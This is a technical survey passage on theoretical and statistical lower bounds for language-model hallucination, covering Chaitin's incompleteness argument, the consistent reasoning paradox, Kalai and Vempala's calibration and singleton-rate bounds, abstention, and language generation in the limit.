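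Suppose a sound system responds to questions of the form "Is the complexity of $x$ greater than $k$?" The proof in *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) searches through the theorems of a formal theory, and the same idea works for any such system. Write a program that goes through all strings in order, runs the system on each, and prints the first one for which the answer is "Yes". This program has to contain the system's own code, of length $c$, and the number $k$, which takes about $\log_2 k$ bits to write down. Its length is therefore about

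$$c + \log_2 k.$$

If $k$ is clearly larger than this and the search ever succeeds, a program of fewer than $k$ bits prints a string whose complexity is greater than $k$, a contradiction. So for large $k$ the system never answers "Yes" about any string. It can affirm that a string is incompressible only if the string is not much longer than the system's own code, so it can do this for only finitely many of the infinitely many incompressible strings.

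*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) illustrates the theorem with ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. If ZFC had a complexity of 5,000 bits, nearly all strings of 6,000 bits would have a complexity above 5,000, but ZFC could not prove this for any of them. Recording 6,000 coin tosses would almost certainly produce such a string.

The theorem is less restrictive for large systems. A one-terabyte language model has about $8 \times 10^{12}$ bits of code and stored numbers, so the argument doesn't limit what the model could affirm about much shorter strings. The length of a theory is also a poor guide to how much it can prove. Chaitin suggested that complexity in some way measures a theory's power, but *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) lists several authors who have criticized the idea.

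Suppose the question is instead whether some program at most half a string's length can print that string. A system that always answers "No" is rarely wrong. Among strings of 100 bits, it errs on fewer than one in 500 trillion, and the share keeps shrinking as strings get longer. By Chaitin's argument, a sound system, which must never err, can answer "No" for only finitely many strings. It can still answer "Yes" for some of the compressible ones, but these make up a vanishing share of all strings. Its coverage therefore tends to zero, whereas a system allowed a tiny error rate can answer for every string.

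### The consistent reasoning paradox

In 2024, Bastounis, Hansen and colleagues added the requirement that a system should handle every phrasing of the same problem. They model an AI system as a computer program and study problems involving numbers, which can be written in many ways. For example, one half can be given as "1/2", as "0.5", or as a procedure that computes it to any desired precision.

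A simplified example shows why phrasing matters. Suppose the question is whether $x$ is greater than 0, where $x$ is one of the numbers 0, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If $x$ is always written as a fraction, a very short program gets every answer right. But suppose $x$ can also be described by a phrase such as "run program P, and let $x$ be $2^{-t}$ if P stops at step $t$, or 0 if P never stops". This description is valid because running P for 20 steps determines $x$ to within a millionth. However, $x$ is greater than 0 exactly when P halts. Answering correctly under every phrasing would therefore require solving the halting problem, so a system that must always answer will be wrong infinitely often.

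The *consistent reasoning paradox* applies to certain problems that a program can answer correctly if each comes in a single fixed phrasing. Any program that always answers and accepts all equivalent phrasings of these problems will make infinitely many errors. A system can avoid these errors by accepting only the fixed phrasing or by abstaining. For any given amount of computing time, some system either answers correctly or outputs "I don't know", and the amount of time affects how often it abstains.

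In the simplified example, the step-limited system from the halting problem does this by answering "Yes" if P stops within the limit and abstaining otherwise. It is never wrong, but if it also answers "No" when $x$ is written as a plain "0", it doesn't treat all phrasings alike. A sound system that responded identically to every description of zero would have to abstain even on whether 0 is greater than 0.

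Bastounis, Hansen and colleagues conclude that a trustworthy system, one that never answers incorrectly, must implicitly compute an "I don't know" function, which determines the questions on which it abstains. Hansen (2026), in a talk at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge, called it an "indeterminacy function" and argued that an AI without one will always hallucinate. Part of this follows from the definition, because if a program always responds with either a correct answer or an abstention, one can compute which questions it will answer by running it. Building a system that abstains on the right questions is harder. The paradox includes problems for which a system cannot determine with more than 50% confidence whether its own answer is correct.

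Hansen also states that a system which is more than 50% sure can rewrite itself to become certain. A standard argument shows how this works for a program that tosses coins and gives the right answer to a question with a probability above one half. One can go through the possible sequences of tosses until those that lead to one particular answer have a combined probability above one half. That answer must be right, because all the wrong answers together have a probability below one half. The argument only removes uncertainty that comes from the program's own coin tosses, so someone who is 70% sure that the schoolteacher was born in autumn cannot become certain by computing for longer.

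### How common the hard cases are

All these theorems concern worst cases, and none gives an error rate or a level of coverage for the questions people usually ask. Even for the halting problem, the hard cases can be rare. Hamkins and Miasnikov show this in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* for a simple theoretical computer whose memory is a tape with one end. Their algorithm is fast and gives the right answer for a share of programs that approaches 100% as the programs get larger. It works because a large program with random instructions, unlike one written for a purpose, will very probably run off the end of the tape before it does anything complicated.

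Another approach gives up soundness for coverage. In *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, Calude and Stay assume a computable probability distribution over running times. For any chosen probability, they show how to calculate a time limit after which a program that is still running has less than that probability of ever stopping. A step-limited system could then answer "runs forever" at the limit instead of abstaining. It would cover every program and rarely be wrong, provided the assumed distribution fits the programs it judges.

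Only experiments can show how well language models judge whether programs that resemble real software halt. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) gave language models 2,328 programs from an international competition for software verification tools. A correct answer earned at most 2 points and "unknown" earned nothing. A model lost 16 points for saying that a halting program runs forever, and 32 for saying that a program that runs forever halts. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, answered "unknown" in no more than 0.5% of cases. When Sultan and colleagues sampled ten answers per program and recorded "unknown" whenever they disagreed, the two models scored 3,520 and 3,448, and only the competition's winning tool scored higher. A weaker model, Qwen3-32B, gained far more from abstaining. Its share of "unknown" answers rose from 2% to 23%,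 and its score rose from 225 to 2,895.

These models are not sound, since nothing guarantees that their answers are correct. When they judged that a program would run forever, they also had to describe an infinite run in a form that a separate tool could check. GPT-5's description passed for only 41% of the programs it correctly judged to run forever. If the models could answer "runs forever" only with a description that passed, GPT-5 would have to abstain on the other 59%.

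## Statistical lower bounds that hold even when abstaining is valid

Computability does not limit how many birthdays a model can store, but training data mention many of them only once or never. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) used this sparsity to prove that a calibrated model produces falsehoods about as often as new text from the same source would contain facts missing from the model's training data.

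Their setting has neither prompts nor abstentions. They later added both with two colleagues, counting "I don't know" as a valid response to every prompt, and still proved a lower bound on errors. The bound allows a model that always abstains to make no errors, because it subtracts a term for miscalibration that is large for such a model.

### Facts that appear once

Kalai and Vempala consider a model that has learned from $n$ documents and generates new ones without a prompt. Each document contains at most one *factoid*, an arbitrary piece of information such as what a certain person had for lunch last Tuesday. All factoids in the training data are true. They call a generated factoid a "hallucination" if it is false. Without a prompt, the model has no question to decline, but a document without a factoid never counts as a hallucination.

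The share of training documents whose fact appears exactly once is an estimate of how often one more document from the same source would contain a fact that the training data lack. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. It works because a training document removed at random can stand in for the new one, and its fact is missing from the remaining documents exactly when it appeared only once. Kalai and Vempala call this share the monofact rate, which is the singleton rate for a setting without prompts.

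If the monofact rate is 20%, about 20% of a calibrated model's output will consist of factoids it has not seen. Some unseen factoids are true, but the training data give no clue as to which, and the false ones are far more numerous. So nearly all of this 20% will be false. More exactly, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\geq\; \text{monofact rate} - \text{miscalibration} - 300\cdot\frac{\text{number of facts}}{\text{number of possible falsehoods}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

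The proof assumes that, given the training data, all unseen factoids are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency in the source. To measure miscalibration, Kalai and Vempala group factoids to which the model gives similar probabilities, average their real frequencies within each group, and compute how far the model's probabilities are from these averages. The measure uses the probability of each piece of information, however the model words it. Older models that predicted each word from the two before it had well-calibrated word probabilities but mostly produced gibberish.

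In general the bound cannot be much higher, because Kalai and Vempala describe a nearly calibrated model that hallucinates no more often than the monofact rate. The model spreads probability equal to the monofact rate evenly over the unseen factoids and the rest evenly over the ones it has seen.

However, the bound is uninformative for some facts. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so for birthdays the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, far more than a monofact rate of 20%. The term is negligible only when falsehoods outnumber facts by many thousands to one, as they do for claims about what someone ate for lunch.

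The monofact rate also depends on the kind of fact. Books and articles are usually mentioned in several places, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for models to invent references. Models were already notorious for doing so, and Kalai and Vempala suggest other causes, such as limited capacity. They also warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, since later stages of training can reduce it while making the model less calibrated.

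### Recognizing a valid response

Kalai and colleagues derive the version of the bound with prompts from a yes-or-no problem they call Is-It-Valid, which is to decide whether a response to a given prompt is valid. They prove that a calibrated model that cannot solve this problem must produce errors.

Let $V_c$ be the valid set for a prompt $c$, and $E_c$ its error set. Prompt $c$ occurs with probability $\mu(c)$ in both training and use. The training distribution gives response $r$ to prompt $c$ with probability $p(r \mid c)$ and never contains an error. The trained model gives that response with probability $\hat p(r \mid c)$. The joint error rate, err, is the probability that the model's response to a random prompt is an error.

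The test for Is-It-Valid consists half of prompts with responses from the training distribution, which are all valid, and half of prompts with a random member of the error set. Write $K$ for the smallest number of errors available for any prompt, $\min|E_c|$, and $k$ for the largest number of valid responses, $\max|V_c|$. For birthdays, $K = 364$, and $k = 2$ because the right date and "I don't know" are both valid. Call a response *likely* if the model gives it a probability above $1/K$, and *unlikely* otherwise. This turns the language model into a classifier, which labels likely responses "valid" and unlikely ones "error". Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be the share of test items that it labels wrongly. Then

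$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{\max_c |V_c|}{\min_c |E_c|} - \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between how often the model produces likely responses and how often the training distribution does.

The proof needs only a few steps:

1. Take any likely error for prompt $c$. Its probability of being the test item is $\mu(c)/(2|E_c|)$, which is at most $\mu(c)/(2K)$. The model produces it with a probability above $\mu(c)/K$, so at least twice as often. Added up, the model's rate of likely errors is at least twice the share of test items that are errors with the label "valid".
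2. The classifier's only other mistake is to label a valid response "error" because it is unlikely. Responses from the training distribution make up half the test. Twice the share of these mistakes therefore equals $P_{\text{low}}$, the probability that a response from the training distribution is unlikely.
3. By the definition of $\delta$, the model itself produces unlikely responses with a probability of at least $P_{\text{low}} - \delta$.
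4. Some of these are valid. But each prompt has at most $k$ valid responses, and the model gives each unlikely one a probability of at most $1/K$, so they account for at most $k/K$ of its output. The model's rate of unlikely errors is then at least $P_{\text{low}} - \delta - k/K$.
5. Adding the likely errors from step 1 to the unlikely errors from step 4 gives the inequality.

To check the bound, suppose the training data always give the right date, and a model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date "error". It is wrong only about the true dates, which makes $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} = 1/2$. The model gives no response a probability above the threshold, so $\delta = 0$. The bound is $1 - 2/364$, or 99.5%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

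No step of the proof requires "I don't know" to be an error. In this example, neither the model nor the data ever abstains, so counting "I don't know" as valid only raises $k$ from 1 to 2, which lowers the bound by 1/364, or about 0.3 percentage points. The inequality also covers questions whose definite answer is too hard to compute. Kalai and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message, where "I don't know" is again a valid response.

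### Calibration at one threshold

The number $\delta$ compares the model with the data at a single threshold, so it is a much weaker test than full calibration, which requires the model's probabilities to be right at every level. Anyone with access to the model and its data could estimate $\delta$ by sampling responses from each and counting how many in each sample have a model probability above the threshold. A model that has learned nothing and gives all responses the same probability has $\delta = 0$.

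Developers train a language model in two stages. In *pretraining*, it learns to predict a large collection of text, and the result is a *base model*. In *post-training*, they adjust its behaviour, often by rewarding good responses. The pretraining objective is to minimize the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log \hat p$ over text from the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues give a short argument that training on this objective keeps $\delta$ small.

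Take a trained model, multiply the probability of every likely response by a factor $s$, and rescale so that the probabilities again add up to 1. Let $\hat P$ be the share of likely responses in the model's output, and $P$ their share in the training distribution. Leaving out prompts for simplicity, the loss becomes

$$L(s) = L(1) - P\log s + \log\bigl(1 + (s-1)\hat P\bigr),$$

and its slope at $s = 1$ is $\hat P - P$. The size of this slope is $\delta$. If likely responses make up 80% of the model's output but only 70% of the data, the slope is positive, and making $s$ slightly smaller than 1 lowers the loss. A model flexible enough for such a simple adjustment will therefore end its training with a $\delta$ close to zero, if the training finds a minimum.

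The loss in this argument is an average over everything the training distribution could produce, not just the examples in the training set. A model that only repeats its training examples never errs if those examples are error-free, and its loss on them can be very low. But it gives zero probability to valid text it has not seen, so its loss on that text is infinite. Kalai and colleagues set this model aside because it fails at the task of pretraining, which is to approximate the whole distribution.

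### Birthdays and the singleton rate

To get a number out of the inequality, one needs to know how badly the classifier does. Kalai and colleagues calculate this for facts without any pattern. Each prompt has one right answer, chosen at random from a set of candidates and independently of all other prompts. The training data give that answer with some probability that depends on the prompt, and otherwise "I don't know". Let sr be the singleton rate, the number of prompts that receive a definite answer exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples $N$. For any training algorithm, with a probability of at least 99%,

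$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta.$$

The proof, which Kalai and colleagues give in a supplement, mainly considers prompts that the training data never answer. For such a prompt, the right date has no effect on the trained model, so we can treat the date as chosen at random after training. If the classifier labels $m$ of the 365 dates "valid", it rejects the right date with probability $1 - m/365$ and accepts a random false date with probability $m/365$. These add up to 1 for every $m$, so when the test has equal numbers of right and false dates, the classifier is wrong half the time. Doubling that error rate gives 1, so $2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is, up to sampling error, at least the probability that the next training example answers a prompt the data have not yet answered. The singleton rate estimates this probability, for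 the same reason as in Turing's method.

With a singleton rate of 0.20, 364 wrong dates per person and $\delta = 0$, the bound depends on the amount of data as follows:

| Training examples | Term for the wrong dates | Term for sampling error | Lower bound on err |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^6$ | 0.005 | 0.118 | 0.08 |
| $10^8$ | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.18 |
| $10^{10}$ | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.19 |

With fewer than about 330,000 examples, the bound is below zero. More data strengthen the bound here only because the table holds the singleton rate fixed. If the number of people were finite, everyone's birthday would appear at least twice given enough data, and the singleton rate would fall to zero.

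Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm that nearly reaches the bound. It memorizes the answers in its training data, abstains at the same rate as in the data, and picks a random date whenever it answers a prompt it has not seen answered. Its $\delta$ is 0, and with $10^8$ examples its error rate is at most 20.1%. The lowest possible error rate for a calibrated model in this example is therefore between 18.0% and 20.1%. Selective risk can be much higher. If only half of the responses in the data are definite answers, the algorithm also answers only half of all prompts, and a joint error rate of 20% means that 40% of its definite answers are false.

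The singleton rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, not by the number of different facts. Kalai and colleagues explain it by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts, which makes the rate easy to misread as a share of different facts. If the data cover 100 million people, of whom 20 million appear once and 80 million appear ten times each, then 20% of the facts appear once. But there are 820 million examples, so the singleton rate is only 2.4%.

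The bound also assumes that people come up in users' questions in the same proportions as in the training data. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and suggest that error rates may be higher when it doesn't hold. They could also be lower, for example if users ask mostly about celebrities whose birthdays appear in thousands of documents.

### What abstaining does to calibration

The model that always abstains gives "I don't know" a probability of 1, so all its responses count as likely. For this model, $\delta$ equals the share of training prompts with a real answer. If 60% of the prompts have one, "I don't know" makes up 40% of the data, and $\delta$ is $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$. Every singleton has a real answer, so the singleton rate cannot exceed $\delta$, apart from sampling error. Subtracting $\delta$ from the singleton rate therefore leaves no positive lower bound, and the theorem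 allows an error rate of zero.

The memorizer, which abstains on every prompt it has not seen answered, also makes no errors. Suppose every prompt in the data comes with an answer and the singleton rate is again 0.20. The memorizer outputs only likely responses. However, about 20% of new training examples would answer a prompt it has not seen, and it gives those answers no probability, so its $\delta$ is about 0.20. The model that always abstains would have a $\delta$ of 1 on the same data.

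With $10^8$ examples, the theorem amounts to

$$\text{err} + \delta \;\geq\; 0.18.$$

An error rate of 5% requires a $\delta$ of at least 0.13, but a $\delta$ that large does not guarantee a low error rate. A model that answers "30 September" for every person it has not seen has a $\delta$ of about 0.20 and is nearly always wrong about those people.

Xu and colleagues define error so that a model cannot escape their theorems by abstaining. Here the calibration requirement has the same effect, because it makes the model abstain about as often as the people who wrote its training data. Those people abstained when they themselves did not know something. The editor of the parish newsletter knew the schoolteacher's birthday and printed it. A model that was not trained on the newsletter lacks that information, but to remain calibrated it has to name dates as often as people like the editor do.

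This explains why, as Kalai and colleagues point out, adding abstentions to the training data does not generally solve the problem. Abstentions in the right places would help, because a prompt whose only response in the data is "I don't know" does not count as a singleton. If that were the only response to every prompt about an obscure birthday, the singleton rate would be near zero.

### Multiple choice without an option to abstain

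When the right answer is the only valid response, a similar bound holds without any condition on calibration. Let every prompt have at least $C$ options, exactly one of them right. Consider all the classifiers one can build by applying a threshold to the probabilities of some type of language model, and let opt be the lowest error rate that any of them achieves on the Is-It-Valid test. Kalai and colleagues prove that every model of that type satisfies

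$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\text{opt}.$$

Their example has two prompts, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", with the options "her mind" and "his mind". A model that predicts each word from the previous two uses only "out of" in both cases, so it cannot distinguish the prompts. Therefore opt is 1/2, and with $C = 2$ the model's error rate is at least 1/2.

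The proof picks the threshold at random between 0 and 1, so a response with probability $\hat p$ is labeled "valid" with probability $\hat p$. The classifier rejects the right answer with probability 1 minus the probability the model assigns to it. When only one response is valid, this equals the model's error rate. The classifier accepts a random wrong option with an average probability of at most $\text{err}/(C-1)$. Its expected error rate on the test is half the sum of these two probabilities. Some threshold does at least as well as this average, and rearranging gives the bound.

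If "I don't know" is also valid, the probability that the model does not give to the right answer is no longer all error. Part of it is abstention. Repeating the proof, with "I don't know" left out of the test, gives

$$\frac{C}{C-1}\,\text{err} + \text{abstention rate} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{opt}.$$

For dates that no model can predict, the right-hand side is about 1. A model that abstains on 60% of them is therefore wrong on about 40%, while one that always abstains makes no errors. So without the calibration condition, the argument limits only the share of prompts a model can answer correctly.

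### Experiments with the singleton rate

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the earlier bound, which doesn't include prompts or abstentions. They began with very simple models trained on 10,000 film records, each listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. The models predicted each item in a record from the one before it. Miao and Kearns varied the monofact rate from 0% to 100% by repeating some films more often than others, following a distribution whose shape they could adjust.

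The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the monofact rate, from about 0% to about 50% when the monofact rate was 100%. Miscalibration also rose, and if the theorem applies to these models, it must have reached about 50% to account for the gap between the two rates.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small, older language models on 10,000 invented biographies, with monofact rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Lower monofact rates again led to fewer hallucinations. To raise miscalibration, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times late in the training of one model, T5-small. This repetition doesn't change the monofact rate, which is a property of the original sample. At a monofact rate of about 28%, hallucinations fell by roughly 40%, but the model learned more slowly. Its accuracy at completing particular facts stayed near the level it had reached before the repetition, whereas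 without the repetition it kept improving.

The results depended on the type of model. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition made hallucinations more frequent, while early repetition reduced them by 8–10%. Repeating examples at both stages had little or no effect on any of the four models. This is consistent with the theorem, under which a miscalibrated model can hallucinate less but does not have to. Miscalibration alone is therefore a poor predictor of how often a model will hallucinate. Miao and Kearns also found that the strength of the relationship between miscalibration and hallucination varied with the model and the data, so they treated the bound as a qualitative guide and did not fit an exact formula.

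Kalai and colleagues cite these experiments as largely confirming the relationship. The experiments are not fully independent of the theory, since the published version lists as reviewers "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", whose initials and affiliations match those of Kalai and Vempala. The training texts also contained no abstentions, so the experiments do not test the bound for the case where "I don't know" is a valid response.

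### Base models and deployed models

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues wrote that hallucinations "are inevitable only for base models". They argue that a model that never errs must have a large $\delta$ wherever the singleton rate is high, and that pretraining keeps $\delta$ small but post-training need not. In a talk on this work that December, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucinations to zero. Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors that remain in deployed models mainly to tests that reward guessing.

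The theorem's lower bound depends on the singleton rate and $\delta$, so it does not exactly separate base models from post-trained ones. It gives no lower bound for a base model that is asked only about national capitals, which appear many times in the training data. It still gives one for a post-trained model whose $\delta$ is small. This can happen when developers continue training on example conversations with the same cross-entropy loss, although the relevant singleton rate is then that of the conversations.

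Direct evidence about $\delta$ is also scarcer than the argument might suggest. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, a 2023 model that was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The chart shows how often the model was right when it chose among the options A to D with a given confidence. Kalai and Vempala, who used the same chart, note that this differs from the calibration in their theorem, which concerns how often a model generates particular pieces of information.

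*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) comes closer because it addresses when a model's probabilities are calibrated for an answer's meaning, not only its wording. Its theory predicts this kind of calibration in models trained with cross-entropy loss, but only if the model can in effect predict the distribution of its own answers before it writes them. Reasoning step by step before answering can break this condition, even in a base model. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration in models trained by reinforcement learning, but it does not rule it out.

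*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) likewise states that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tasks and that post-training harms calibration even when it improves accuracy. It treats the loss of calibration as a defect to repair. Kalai and colleagues, by contrast, write that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated", because they should not hallucinate.

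These positions are compatible because they concern different kinds of calibration. The memorizer is certain of every answer it gives and is always right, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated. Its $\delta$ is large only because it answers a smaller share of questions than are answered in the training data. A developer can therefore aim for a model with accurate stated confidence and a large $\delta$. Post-training that makes a model overconfident damages the useful kind of calibration, and any resulting increase in $\delta$ does not make the answers true.

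Researchers who apply the bound to real models have to assume that $\delta$ is small. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), for example, presents the bound as a way to estimate hallucination rates from simple statistics of the training data, provided the model is well enough calibrated. For a deployed model with an unknown $\delta$, the singleton rate alone gives no minimum error rate.

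Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, question whether calibration is the right condition. They return to the setting without prompts and conclude that a model could avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration only if it never produced a statement absent from its training data. They call the probability of producing such a statement the innovation rate.

Suppose at most $K$ statements are true (here $K$ is not the number of errors per prompt), $|U|$ statements do not appear in the data, and the data make all the unseen statements equally likely to be true. Any particular new statement is then true with probability at most $K/|U|$. If this bound is 1/365, then with probability at least 90%, at least 97% of a model's new statements will be false. The result holds for both calibrated and uncalibrated models, and more training data does not weaken it as long as the innovation rate stays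 the same.

Das and Srivastava also trained simple word-prediction models on 2,350 customer reviews and had people and language models judge whether the generated texts could be reviews. The share of texts that failed closely tracked the innovation rate. The models were so crude that this is weak evidence about current models, and Das and Srivastava leave open whether the relationship holds for those.

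Under their condition, miscalibration does not help the model that answers "30 September" for every unknown person, because it still produces new statements about facts it could not have learned. The memorizer produces no such statements, provided that "I don't know" counts as already seen. The restriction applies only to facts without a pattern, so a model that has learned to compare numbers can still produce a true inequality that nobody has written down.

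## Text generation: counting false statements, missing statements or both

Where facts follow a pattern, a model can produce true statements that nobody has written down. Whether it can keep doing so without error depends partly on whether leaving out a true statement also counts as an error. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a game in which one can change only this part of the definition. The game has no questions for the model to decline. The model must produce a new statement in every round, but it chooses which one, so the counterpart of abstaining is to leave many true statements out.

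*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) mentions a model whose only output is "I am a language model". This model never hallucinates, and neither does one that only repeats true training data. Requiring a model to generate something new rules out both. This requirement serves the same purpose as Xu and colleagues' requirement that a model always answer, but it is much easier to meet.

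### The game

In this field a *language* is an infinite set of strings, which one can think of as all the true statements in one possible world. Both players know a numbered list of candidate languages $L_1, L_2, L_3, \dots$, which may go on forever. (Mathematicians call a collection *countable* if one can number its members like this.) An adversary secretly chooses one candidate, $K$, and lists its strings one per round, in any order, as long as every string in $K$ appears sooner or later. After each round $t$, the generator outputs a string $a_t$. If $S_t$ is the set of strings listed so far, the generator succeeds when there is a round $t^*$ such that

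$$a_t \in K \setminus S_t \quad \text{for every } t \geq t^*.$$

From some round on, every output must be true and new, but errors before that round don't count. The generator gets no feedback on whether its outputs are true, and the adversary shows it only true strings. In this literature, a "hallucination" is any output outside $K$.

### All whole numbers, or all but one

*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) gives a collection simple enough to work through by hand. The target is either the set of all whole numbers from 1 upwards or that set with one number missing. The generator's input does not specify whether a number is missing, or which one.

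Suppose the generator always names a number larger than any that either player has named. It may name the missing number once, but it never repeats it, so it makes at most one error. No generator can guarantee fewer errors, because the first number it names could be the missing one. The generator also can never determine whether its one error has already occurred. If the adversary lists the numbers in order and the missing one is a billion, the error comes after almost a billion correct outputs.

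Now suppose the generator also fails if it leaves anything out. At each round it has a set of numbers it can produce, and from some round on this set must contain every true number not yet listed and nothing false. An adversary can defeat any such generator. It holds back 1 and lists 2, 3, 4 and so on. If this continued forever, the target would be every whole number except 1, so the generator must eventually drop 1 from its set. The adversary then lists 1 and holds back another unlisted number until the generator drops that one, and repeats this so that every number is eventually listed. The target is then the set of all whole numbers, and the generator has left out a true number infinitely often. If the generator never drops the number being held back, the adversary never lists it, and the generator's set always contains a false number.

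### Why validity alone is always possible

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a single algorithm succeeds at the original game for every countable collection. The strategy of guessing the first language that contains every string the adversary has listed so far fails if a language before $K$ contains all of $K$ and other strings too. If $L_1$ is the set of all whole numbers, for example, the strategy never moves on to $L_2$ and might name the missing number repeatedly.

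Their algorithm is more cautious. A candidate is *consistent* if it contains every string listed so far, and *critical* if it is consistent and lies inside every consistent candidate before it. In round $t$, the algorithm looks at the first $t$ candidates, finds the last critical one, and outputs a new string from it.

This works because only finitely many candidates come before $K$ in the list. Each one that lacks some string of $K$ becomes inconsistent when the adversary lists that string, so after some round every consistent candidate before $K$ contains all of $K$. From then on $K$ is critical. The last critical candidate is either $K$ itself or a later one, which by definition lies inside $K$, so everything the algorithm takes from it is true, and the algorithm doesn't need to find out which candidate is $K$.

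With the whole numbers, the algorithm eventually leaves out at most one number, the smallest it has not yet seen. If a number is missing from the true set, that number eventually becomes the smallest unseen one and remains so. If none is missing, the algorithm may always be leaving out a number that belongs to the set.

That loss is small, but in other collections the algorithm omits much more, narrowing its output to what Kleinberg and Mullainathan call increasingly "thin" subsets of $K$. They compare this to mode collapse, in which some generative models produce valid outputs that hardly vary, and leave open whether every valid generator must give up variety in this way.

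### When nothing may be missing

The answer depends on a problem Mark Gold studied in the 1960s. The game is the same, but the player has the harder task of eventually naming the target language itself. Gold showed that this is often impossible, and in 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly when it can be done. Each candidate $L$ must have a *tell-tale*, a finite set of its strings that no other candidate lying entirely within $L$ contains in full. The set of all whole numbers has no tell-tale, because any finite set of numbers is also contained in a candidate that lacks some other number. Collections that meet Angluin's condition are called *identifiable*. Few interesting collections meet it, and even the regular languages, the patterns that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognize, do not.

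Kalavasis and colleagues draw the examples at random from $K$ instead of letting an adversary order them. By their definition, a model has *breadth* if the probability that it can produce every unseen string of $K$ approaches 1 as the number of examples grows. They prove that if a collection is not identifiable, no model in a large class can have both breadth and validity. Validity is possible if breadth is not required. The probability that a suitable generator can produce anything false or already seen then falls exponentially with the number of examples.

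The class consists of generators for which a program can decide whether a given string is a possible output. It includes every generator that writes one token at a time with finite computation per token, even if it makes random choices or calls another program such as a code interpreter. The proof needs this condition because, if the possible outputs are exactly the unseen truths, anyone who can test whether a string is a possible output can compare the outputs with each candidate and identify $K$.

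*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) later removed the condition. It generalizes the adversary's trick with the held-back number to show that full breadth is possible exactly when the collection is identifiable, with no restriction on the generator. The proof uses only the fact that a generator cannot have full breadth for two different languages at once, so it also applies to other goals. For example, unless the collection is identifiable, no generator can guarantee even that its hallucination rate is strictly lower when measured against the true language than against any rival.

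Both papers also study weaker kinds of breadth, such as *approximate breadth*, which lets the generator miss finitely many true strings. For the whole numbers, the generator can achieve this by offering every number larger than any listed so far. Once the adversary has listed a number larger than the missing one, everything the generator offers is true, and it leaves out only finitely many true numbers. But the set of offered numbers keeps shrinking. If it has to stop changing at some point, as the output of a finished model would, the adversary wins again by holding back a number in the set until the generator removes it, then listing that number and choosing another to hold back.

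| What the generator must manage from some round on | Collections for which it is possible | Whole-number collection |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing false | all countable ones | possible |
| Nothing false, finitely many truths missing | those that meet a weaker form of Angluin's condition | possible |
| The same, with a set of outputs that stops changing | identifiable ones | impossible |
| Nothing false, nothing missing | identifiable ones | impossible |

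The weaker condition in the second row allows a smaller candidate to contain the tell-tale, provided the candidate lacks only finitely many strings of $L$. The regular languages fail this condition too, so allowing finitely many missing statements does not help much in general.

*Unambiguous generation* permits false statements as long as the generator's outputs are closer to $K$ than to any other candidate, where distance is the number of strings on which two sets differ. For example, if $K$ is all whole numbers except 7 and another candidate is all whole numbers, a generator that outputs every whole number fails, because its outputs differ from $K$ by one string and match the other candidate exactly.

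Charikar and Pabbaraju relax the definition differently, in what they call exhaustive generation. The examples stop at some point and the generator continues alone. It may then produce finitely many falsehoods, but the examples and all its outputs, from before and after that point, must together cover all of $K$. The task becomes trivial for the whole numbers, since a generator that counts 1, 2, 3 and so on covers everything and is wrong at most once. But Charikar and Pabbaraju found a collection of regular languages for which even exhaustive generation is impossible.

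### Breadth as a share

One can also measure how much of $K$ the generator produces over the whole game. Put the strings of $K$ in a fixed order $k_1, k_2, \dots$ and let $O$ be the set of everything the generator ever outputs. The *lower density* of the output is

$$\liminf_{N \to \infty} \frac{|O \cap \{k_1, \dots, k_N\}|}{N},$$

which is the largest share that the output reaches or comes arbitrarily close to among the first $N$ strings for all large $N$. The *upper density* replaces the lower limit with the upper one, so it gives credit for a share that the output approaches only again and again.

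A generator can be almost perfectly valid and still score zero. Suppose it always names a number larger than any used so far. An adversary could alternate between jumping to ten times the largest number so far and filling in the smallest number skipped. The generator then names only about two numbers each time the largest number gains a digit, so its share of the numbers tends to zero. A generator that instead names the smallest number neither player has used still errs at most once, because it never repeats itself. It also gets at least about half of the numbers, because the players take turns and it skips nothing.

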